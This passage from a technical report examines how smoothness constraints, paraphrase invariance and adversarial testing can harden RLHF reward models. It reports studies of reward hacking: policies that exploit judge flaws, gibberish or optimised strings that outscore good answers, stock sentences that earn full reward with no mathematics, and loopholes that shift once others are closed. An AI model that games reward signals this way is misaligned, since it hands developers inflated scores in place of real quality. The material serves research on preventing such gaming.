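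Checking pairs one at a time can miss a conflict. If an incomplete but cautious answer E must score 1 below A and 1 above C, then A and C must differ by 2, even if the list specifies a gap of only 1 between them. The developer can catch this by treating the score of every labelled text as an unknown and solving a small linear programme for the smallest L that satisfies all the inequalities together. The McShane–Whitney result then guarantees that some reward defined on all texts fits the chosen scores with that L.

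### Finding the closest pairs

The test has a precedent in image classification. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart differently labelled images were, using the largest change in any pixel as the distance. In four standard collections, the distance between the closest such images was at least three times the size of the perturbations researchers usually test. They proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly and gives the same label to everything within distance r of that image. Such a classifier can be made by rounding a function with a local Lipschitz constant of 1/r. They argue that accuracy and robustness therefore don't have to conflict for these perturbations, and that when they do, the cause is existing training methods.

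Their construction also shows why a reward model needs the upper limit. For two classes, the function is

f(y) = (distance to the nearest bad text − distance to the nearest good text) / 2r

Under word edits, the closest safe and dangerous answers are one edit apart, so 2r = 1, and f gives A a score of 1, B a score of 2, C −1 and D −2. Both warnings score higher than both dangerous answers, but B scores one point more than A only because it is further from any dangerous text. A classifier removes that difference by rounding, as score discretisation would, but a policy trained on the raw score would learn to write like B.

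The measurements depend heavily on which examples the collection contains. In MNIST, the closest training images of different digits were 0.737 apart, yet Tramèr and colleagues could often change the digit people saw with an alteration of no more than 0.4. Preference data probably have the same problem, since two sampled responses to one prompt rarely differ by a single "not". The developer has to write the closest notice pairs and should add pairs from the policy's own outputs.

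One bad label can ruin the test in the other direction. Yang and colleagues had to drop three of the 73,257 images in a collection of house numbers. One was a duplicate with conflicting labels, which would have put two classes at distance zero. For a reward model, such a pair would make the lower limit infinite. It makes sense to read the pairs that set each limit before trusting that limit, because some will be labelling errors and the rest will show where the distance fails.

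### What happens when two constraints apply at once

A natural response to a failed test is to impose a second constraint. Suppose a reward has bound L₁ under distance d₁ and bound L₂ under d₂. Between any two texts, the tighter limit applies. But we can also get from y to y′ through other texts, using whichever constraint is tighter at each step, and the limits add up along the way. The largest possible score difference is therefore the cost of the cheapest chain:

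|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ minimum over chains y = z₀, z₁, …, z_k = y′ of Σ min(L₁ · d₁(z_{i−1}, z_i), L₂ · d₂(z_{i−1}, z_i))

This limit is exact. If D(y, y′) is the right-hand side and we fix one text a, the reward r(y) = D(y, a) satisfies both constraints and reaches the limit between y and a for every y.

Adding paraphrase invariance to a bound of L per word edit forces A and B to share a score. Suppose the developer also treats C and D as equivalent, although they differ slightly in meaning. Seven edits separate A from D, but their scores can now differ by at most L, because deleting "not" turns A into C, and C and D must share a score. The same limit applies to B and D, which are two edits apart. At L = 0.1, D can therefore score at most 0.1 above A, which rules out the earlier reward that was smooth under edits but scored D half a point above A.

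A and B are now at distance zero, so they no longer set an upper limit on L, but L must still be at least 1. A second constraint can only bring texts closer together, so it can fix a distance that puts equivalent texts too far apart but not one that puts opposite texts too close. It can also raise the lower limit. B and D alone required only L ≥ 0.5, but now every phrasing of the warning is as close to the dangerous answers as the closest phrasing is. Wrongly merging A with C would force all four texts to have the same score.

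The combination is useful against long rewrites that also contain small defects. At L = 0.1, a complete rewrite of a 300-word answer that introduces two misspellings can gain up to 30 points without invariance, but at most 0.2 with it. At L = 1, the limit with invariance rises to 2 points, and it can't be tightened for typos alone because a typo and a deleted "not" both count as one edit. Correcting the spelling before scoring would remove ordinary typos and leave the edit bound to cover defects that no paraphraser produces, such as stray symbols and junk strings.

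If the trouble is that opposite texts are too close, the developer has to add distances instead of constraints. Let

d = word edits + c · semantic distance

and put the safe and dangerous answers at semantic distance 1. With c = 69, A and C are 70 apart and A and B are still 7 apart, so L = 1/70 passes the test exactly. A typo can then change the reward by only 0.014. Paraphrase invariance can be imposed on top of this to deal with long rewrites. The catch is that nearly all the weight now rests on the semantic distance. If it fails to register the missing "not", A can outscore C by no more than a typo's worth.

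### Open-ended chat

For a grader of general conversation, the ignore list should include typos, the order of independent points, and jargon that adds nothing. The notice list should include factual errors, missing information, and failure to answer the question. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides evidence on less obvious features by comparing how often reward models and people prefer the altered version in pairs of responses that differ in one feature. The mismatch exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was only about 15% for structure. Vagueness therefore belongs on the notice list, with the vaguer response treated as worse, while structure can probably be left off both lists.

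Length doesn't fit either list, because a word count can't distinguish padding, which should be ignored, from added substance, which should be noticed. Preference data favour long responses, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always preferring the longer response reproduces about 57% of human labels in two large collections. But it also describes two corrections for length that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

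For this grader, the best choice is semantic equivalence, applied as a soft penalty on sampled pairs, plus a loose edit-distance bound for junk text. The paraphrase loss can impose this penalty, though Srivastava and colleagues warn that the style variations it covers don't resemble those a reward model meets in use. They also rewrote the worse of two answers to match the better one's content while keeping its own style, then labelled the rewrite and the better answer a tie. Of the kinds of tie they tried, this one gave the best average accuracy on Wu and colleagues' transformed inputs, while ties on unrelated questions did best on the original benchmark.

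Their loss for a tie with score gap Δ is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is close to a constant plus Δ²/8 for small gaps and grows only linearly for large ones. This makes it forgiving. If the data contain one pair twice, once correctly labelled as a preference and once wrongly as a tie, the combined loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or 1.1 points, and judges would still choose the better response 75% of the time. The squared penalty with α = 10 left less than 5% of the true gap after a similar mistake.

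The remaining weakness is flattery. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a statistically significant bias towards agreeing with the user in all five reward models it tested, though four recent ones did much better than an older one. Simple linear corrections don't remove this bias, because inside the model it points in the same direction as the reward signal. A distance between responses also has trouble with flattery, because "You're right" can be correct or harmful depending on whether the user is right, so the same change of wording belongs on different lists for different prompts. Suppressing other biases may even push the policy towards flattery, since *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation towards the rest.

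### Mathematics and code

Here the ignore list contains notation, variable names, layout and equivalent forms of an answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The notice list contains single-character changes, such as a minus sign, a digit, or "<" in place of "<=". If changing one character can make a solution worthless, L must be at least the full range of the reward per edit, and an edit constraint with that L rules out nothing. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) concede in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one could argue there is no continuity here, since the true reward in reasoning may be nonzero only for one exact answer.

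The distance that fits is 0 between answers that a checker finds equivalent and 1 between all others, with L equal to the full range. The checker then does the grading, and the developer may not need a learned reward model. The choice of checker matters more as answers get more complicated. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained policies with a rule-based checker and with language models as checkers. The results hardly differed when the answers were numbers or simple expressions but varied a lot for complex mathematical objects. The best checker in the paper, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 95.24% agreement on 168 test cases, with eight errors.

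These errors take the same two forms discussed throughout this report. Rule-based checkers are oversensitive to form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that they often reject correct answers, especially as the policy gets stronger. Checkers built from language models were more accurate on fixed test sets but easier for a policy to exploit during training. The recommendation is to use rules where they are precise and complete, to add a model only to recover correct answers the rules reject, and to prefer models that classify an answer over those that write out a verdict.

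A learned reward model may still be needed to judge the quality of a proof's explanation or a program's design. A checker that compares only final answers will reward a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. For code, the developer can easily make the score exactly invariant to formatting and comments by reformatting every program and deleting its comments before scoring. This would remove the effect of Wu and colleagues' misleading comments, but also the effect of helpful ones.

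### Refusing harmful requests

A refusal grader has to take the prompt as input, because the same refusal is right for one request and wrong for another. "How do I kill a Python process?" is two word edits from "How do I kill a person?". If "I can't help with that" should score 2 points lower in reply to the first question than to the second, the bound on score change per word edit to the prompt must be at least 1. Someone can also hide the second question in a role-play that adds 200 words. If this should change the refusal's score by no more than 0.1, the bound can be at most 0.0005.

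Semantic equivalence suits both requests and responses here. Requests for the same thing should be at distance zero however the user disguises them, and so should refusals that differ only in their apologies. Responses can be grouped more coarsely than in chat, because plain refusals of the same harmful request are about equally good. The notice list should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and responses that differ in whether they supply the dangerous information.

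Results from Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the notice list matters most. They trained six pairs of reward models on different base models and designs, and compared safety accuracy on RewardBench with that of ordinary training. Their method, which uses targeted rewrites as well as ties, raised safety accuracy by 8 to 15 points in every case. An earlier method, which adds comparisons unrelated to the prompt but no targeted rewrites, changed it by −3 to +6 points. In best-of-n selection, Srivastava and colleagues' method led to fewer harmful responses, and its advantage grew with n. The rate of refusing harmless prompts stayed similar, which suggests that the reward models had not simply learned to favour refusals.

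The weak point is a response that belongs to two groups, such as one that opens with a refusal and then supplies the instructions anyway. Whoever judges equivalence must read to the end and recognise disguised requests. The reward model lacked these same skills, so both it and the judge are likely to miss new disguises.

### Flatness in the policy's parameters

Some methods promise smoothness without measuring any distance between the texts a reward model scores. Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how the policy is trained. Their objective is

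average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's parameters‖²

To estimate the effect of the penalty, they compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, compute the gradient again and compare the two. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely change its reward. They argue that reward hacking often occurs at sharp peaks instead. In a test with Qwen 2.5 at 3 billion parameters, the policy trained with the gradient penalty beat reference responses 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty and 44.2% for no penalty. When a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed to 1.9% true accuracy without a penalty, but reached 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

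The distance between texts returns in their theory. They assume that the true reward is L-Lipschitz over responses, and they consider pairs of responses within distance δ whose learned rewards differ by more than K. If such pairs make up a share P of those the policy writes, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.1 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.025. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is hard to define for language, that their proof assumes continuous outputs, and that the method may favour a region that is flat but wrong. A reward model that overrates every confident answer by the same amount would create such a region. The penalty is a sensible substitute when nobody can retrain the reward model or when no distance passes the feasibility test. It adds little computing time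 because generating responses takes far longer than the update.

### A penalty based on distance between tokens

The KL penalty compares probabilities token by token and ignores how similar the tokens are. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a model describing a picture of a small cat. If the starting model says "cat", a policy that says "kitten" has changed less than one that says "table", but KL treats the two changes alike. They replace KL with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, with each move weighted by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. An approximation restricted to likely tokens and near neighbours adds only 2.5% to the time per training step. With a 2-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred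 the results to those of KL training 60.8% of the time for summaries and 61.6% for dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it preferred them 53.2% of the time for summaries, which could be chance if that figure is also based on about 250 comparisons.

There is a real mathematical link to Lipschitz rewards. Suppose we measured the Wasserstein distance W between whole responses, using the same distance d as the constraint. Pairing the responses of the two policies in the cheapest way, each pair differs in reward by at most L · d, so

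|average reward of π − average reward of π_ref| ≤ L · W(π, π_ref)

A developer could then limit the policy's total gain by restricting either factor. The bound doesn't apply directly to the method of Na and colleagues, which compares one token at a time.

Their penalty could replace a reward constraint when the reward model is fixed and the main worry is that the policy's content will drift. It is a poor defence against phrasings the reward model favours, because it penalises switching to a synonym less than KL does. If the reward model overrates B's wording, the policy can adopt that wording with a smaller penalty than under KL. Token embeddings may also place words with opposite effects close together, and then the penalty for changing "unsafe" to "safe" would be small.

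## Testing whether the constrained reward model can still be exploited

None of the constraints and penalties described so far rules out every gap that a policy could exploit, so the developer has to look for the remaining gaps. It makes sense to run the tests that need little compute before training a policy, because a failure there can spare the developer a training run.

| Test | Distance it probes | What counts as failure |
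|---|---|---|
| reword a response without changing its meaning | semantic distance, which should be zero | the scores differ by more than the tolerance t |
| change a few words so that the answer becomes wrong, or swap in a similar prompt | edit and embedding distance, which are small here | the right answer doesn't win by the required gap g |
| score text far from ordinary language | distance from the nearest labelled text | nonsense outscores a good answer |
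| train a policy against the reward model | all of them, on the texts the policy can reach | the reward rises while true quality stalls or falls |

The values of t and g come from the feasibility test, which used only distances, but the developer can now measure actual scores. If the developer divides each score gap by the distance between the two texts, the largest ratio found is a lower bound on the reward model's Lipschitz constant. A single pair with a ratio above L therefore shows that a penalty failed to enforce L, but the constant could still exceed L even if every tested pair stays within it.

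Even if 300 rewordings all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a best-of-n sample of 100 candidates would have a 63% chance of including at least one failure.

### Rewordings and reversals

*Reward Under Attack* runs a similar sequence on process reward models, which score the steps of a chain of reasoning. The tests on fixed texts used two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. GPT-4o altered solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers compared the scores before and after. The table gives the average change, with the standard deviation in brackets:

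| Change | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewording | no | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| adding words | no | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| removing words | no | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| adding a false assumption | yes | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| changing the numbers in the question | yes | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| substituting another question | yes | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |

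Rewording moved the score by less than 0.1 for the great majority of solutions. The models scored errors much less consistently. Qwen gave almost no credit to many solutions with a false assumption, but scored many other such solutions as highly as before. The paper's text and table conflict on substituted questions. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises them and Qwen mostly doesn't, but the table shows a larger average drop for Qwen.

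Substituting the question leaves the response unchanged, so a constraint that holds the prompt fixed doesn't cover this failure. Adding a false assumption to a long solution is a small change under edit distance, and probably under embedding distance too, so a tight constraint could make Skywork's insensitivity worse. A developer can check for this by dividing the average drop for a reversal by the standard deviation under rewording. For false assumptions, this ratio is 26 for Qwen and 3 for Skywork. It rises if the constraint works as intended and stays the same if the constraint only shrinks every score.

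*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already tested sensitivity to small changes. It used "contrast instructions", which are pairs of similar prompts with different right answers, such as one asking what RAM stands for in computing and another asking about ROM. The pairs kept were those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, which is a Euclidean distance of 0.45 to 0.71 for unit vectors. The reward model should score each prompt's own response above the other response, and each response higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt.

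Reward models built on LLaMA-7B chose the right response 53.6% of the time and the right prompt 49.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three of the researchers judged 100 examples and scored about 82% on both tasks. The same reward models reached 75.6% on ordinary preference data, so the usual accuracy test had not revealed the problem. Current models may well do better than these older ones.

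Shen and colleagues raised the two results slightly, to 57.3% and 54.1%, with two forms of smoothing. They replaced words with synonyms during training and, when scoring, averaged each reward with those of very similar training examples. So smoothing doesn't have to reduce sensitivity, although both results started near chance.

Training a reward model directly on contrast examples also improved the policy trained against it. People preferred this policy's answers 42.2% of the time and the ordinary policy's 31.1% of the time, and were otherwise undecided. Usefulness ratings rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed.

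### Text far from ordinary language

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reports that a top-ranked reward model gave random strings low scores but scored gibberish found through optimisation above good reference answers. A developer who tests only random strings would therefore miss the problem.

A constraint anchored only on ordinary text offers little protection against high rewards for nonsense. A penalty on sampled pairs includes no nonsense strings, and under edit distance the upper limit on reward is loosest far from the labelled texts. Under text embeddings, the constraint can even force a nonsense string to score high, because the encoder also learned from ordinary text and may place the string close to a good answer. The developer therefore needs low-scoring examples of nonsense too, whichever distance the constraint uses.

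A KL penalty protects better against nonsense strings than against favoured phrasings. Suppose the starting model gives each token of a 100-token nonsense string a probability of e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. A policy that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence of 1,000 from the starting model. With τ = 0.1, the penalty would be 100 points, probably far more than any reward the string could receive. Setting τ to zero removes this protection.

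A reward model that passes this test may still be unsafe to train against. *Reward Under Attack* searched for strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the best string raised the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.305 to 0.924. The score of the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model changed much less. Qwen's score fell, yet Qwen did worst when used to train a policy.

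### Training a policy on the reward

They used GRPO to train a small language model on competition mathematics problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. Their main result is a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. In the individual runs, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 with Skywork-1.5B, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero because the policy had learned to write one stock sentence with no mathematics in it. The problems were very hard for a model of this size, so accuracy could not fall far, and the failure is that the reward rose so much without a similar rise in accuracy.

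To find out what Skywork was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| from the starting model | 0.246 |
| from the trained policy | 0.641 |
| from the trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had added 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of it. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style.

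This seems to conflict with the finding that rewording barely affects scores, but the difference may be partly due to model size. The fixed-text tests used 7-billion-parameter models, while the 43% comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was also far easier to fool in the search for strings. Small changes can also accumulate. If one rewording can raise the score by as much as 0.1, two in succession can raise it by as much as 0.2, although all three texts mean the same thing.

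Selection probably matters most. The fixed-text tests reworded ordinary solutions, while the policy had learned to write in the style that the reward model overrates. Suppose each wording adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the score. If rewording changes the score with a standard deviation of 0.05, each wording contributes a standard deviation of 0.035. A gain of 0.169 is then 4.8 standard deviations above average, which about one ordinary text in a million would reach. A test on thousands of solutions would almost certainly miss it, but training can reach such a gain by making favoured phrasings slightly more common at each step. This calculation is only an illustration because it mixes figures from two models.

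The other 57% is more worrying for anyone who relies on paraphrase invariance, because it remained after rewording. A reward model that ignored wording completely would therefore still have given the trained policy nearly twice the starting model's reward, even though almost all of the policy's solutions were wrong. Removing this 57% would require a reward model that is more sensitive to errors.

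### Measuring true quality during training

The policy test needs a measure of quality that the policy isn't trained on, such as human ratings, checked answers or an outside benchmark. In most domains that measure is imperfect. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task where they could compute the true score exactly. A language model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request and name the features of the request that mattered to the decision. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could determine which features mattered.

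They then trained the model for 150 steps against imperfect checkers. Before each run, they measured how often the checker preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. The true score started at 0.731.

| What the checker rewards | Prefers the worse text | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| the exact features that mattered | 0% | 0.871 |
| the same, but some related features look alike | 3.0% | 0.844 |
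| naming the features that mattered, with no penalty for extra ones | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| naming enough features to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.667 |
| only the right decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |

With the checker that only required an explanation to name enough features, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. This checker was too invariant because it gave precise and padded explanations the same score. The policy learned to pad because naming nearly every feature was an easy way to name enough of them. In ten further runs with other models and settings, this checker always did damage, though the amount varied. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs.

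The checker that looked only at the decision had the highest error rate but did less harm. Every response soon got full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues also found that gaps did no harm when they didn't change the ranking of responses. A developer can estimate the same error rate from notice-list pairs, but should also check whether the reward model overrates bad responses and whether its scores still vary within a group.

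The test should run for at least as many steps as the training it is meant to protect. In *ScalePRM* (2025), two process reward models reached a training reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. Training with a reward model that scored only whole responses seemed to work until about step 400, then suddenly collapsed, so a 200-step test would have missed the failure. Benchmark accuracy dropped to nearly zero in all of these runs.

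The developer also has to read responses to many prompts side by side, because some habits are a problem only when they are common. One counselling reply that opens with "Okay" is fine, but it is a problem when most replies do. Baldo and colleagues listed 20 such habits, and by the end of ordinary training more than 90% of replies showed at least one. The true utility u(x, y) concerns a single response, so it doesn't capture this damage.

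### Which gap the policy uses first

Testing will usually find more flaws than a developer can fix at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show how to rank them. They trained a small policy on mathematics, with other language models judging its answers, and tracked 14 known flaws in those judges. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced answers that fit the flaw by how often the judge accepted those answers. This product, which they call exposure, gives the expected number of rewarded examples per training step.

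Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. A flaw that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts 30% of the time is rewarded about 3 times per step. A flaw that appears in only 0.3% of them but that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The judge has a higher error rate on the second flaw, but the policy will probably exploit the first one sooner.

In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs. The flaws were naturally so rare that Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy beforehand to make them more common, and without this fine-tuning they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore tests the ranking well, but gives little idea of how often such flaws would appear on their own.

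All the exploitation happened on hard prompts. GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group, so in a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the responses, an accepted one gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is about 1.9 when q is 20%, roughly the acceptance rate on hard prompts, and 0.7 when q is 64%, roughly the rate on easy ones. A test that uses only prompts the policy can already answer would probably miss the problem.

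### Adding the failures to the training data

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for poor responses that a reward model scores highly and use them as training data. Each poor response becomes the rejected response in a preference pair, and the preferred one is an ordinary response to the same prompt with an above-average score. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and search again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

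The policy trained on real preference data then kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a simulated setting, its best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was delaying the decline. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

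Nobody labelled the new pairs by hand. When people checked samples from searches against three larger reward models, they agreed that the high-scoring response was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, so some of the added labels are probably wrong or should be ties.

A Lipschitz constraint could make each of these pairs more useful by also keeping the scores of nearby variants low, as in the example of "Okay" and "Alright". But lowering the score of C, the dangerous answer about warfarin, would also limit the score of A, the correct warning one word away. Combining the constraint with such pairs is safer for junk text, because few good texts are close to it. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

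A reward model that fails the reversal test could be trained with the method in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025). A generator learns to write reasoning steps with increasingly subtle errors, while the reward model learns to detect them.

### Why the tests have to be repeated

Every result so far depends on which texts the policy writes. Training changes those texts, so a gap that was harmless at first can become exploitable.

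Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation move from one flaw to another within single runs. In three of four runs, a second flaw had replaced the first by step 300, although the second flaw's initial exposure was lower than that of any flaw exploited in the main runs. Once most responses in each group exploited the first flaw, their rewards no longer stood out, and a flaw that the judge accepted more often could start to replace it. When the researchers blocked the first flaw, exploitation moved to another after a delay of only 10 to 20 steps.

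Larger repairs are also temporary. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from the habits they had discovered and added them to 30,000 existing ones. The retrained reward model's test accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original, and the next policy hacked it as well, mostly through new habits. This is consistent with Bukharin and colleagues' result, since they also delayed the decline more than they raised the peak. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which new rules close each loophole that a model exploits. The model kept finding new loopholes over 100 rounds. Many of the rules blocked the visible form of an exploit but left the underlying method intact.

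Some recent systems therefore update the reward during training. In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model examines the policy's latest responses every five steps and proposes changes to the scoring system. The system rescores the same stored responses under the old and new versions, and adopts a change only if it corrects a scoring failure without disturbing scores that were already right. The paper reports better writing and role-play than with fixed scoring. Any developer could use the rescoring step by keeping every past failure and testing each new reward model on all of them.

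Updating both sides together has its own risks. Wang and colleagues warn about shared blind spots, and *$V_1$* (2026) describes a collapse that can occur when one model learns both to solve problems and to check solutions. The model can earn a high reward for checking by writing empty solutions, which are easy to recognise as wrong. The paper's remedy is to train the checker only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

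Updating the reward model jointly with the policy is safer when an outside source can verify answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every policy step, using answers that a rule-based checker has confirmed as correct and incorrect versions of those answers. The checker is right 96% of the time when it accepts an answer, but it recognises only 63% of correct answers. The method reduced reward hacking and raised average accuracy by 0.54%. Open-ended tasks have no such checker, so people would have to label some of the policy's latest responses.

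Between full tests, a developer can reword a sample of the current policy's responses and track how far their scores fall. This check needs no quality labels, and a growing drop suggests that the policy is getting more of its reward from style. The check won't detect wrong content that survives rewording, so the developer also has to repeat the reversal test on the policy's latest texts.

Baldo and colleagues' own remedy does not change the reward model. During training, a language model reads samples of the policy's responses and writes penalties for suspicious habits, and a judge subtracts 0.5 points for each habit it finds. Final counselling quality was 3.80 with penalties and 3.37 without, and story quality was 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without. The share of replies opening with "Okay" still grew as before until a penalty named that habit. These penalties can also break a smoothness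 constraint. If L is 0.1 per word and removing one word avoids a penalty, the total reward can rise by up to 0.6, so the developer has to test the combined reward.
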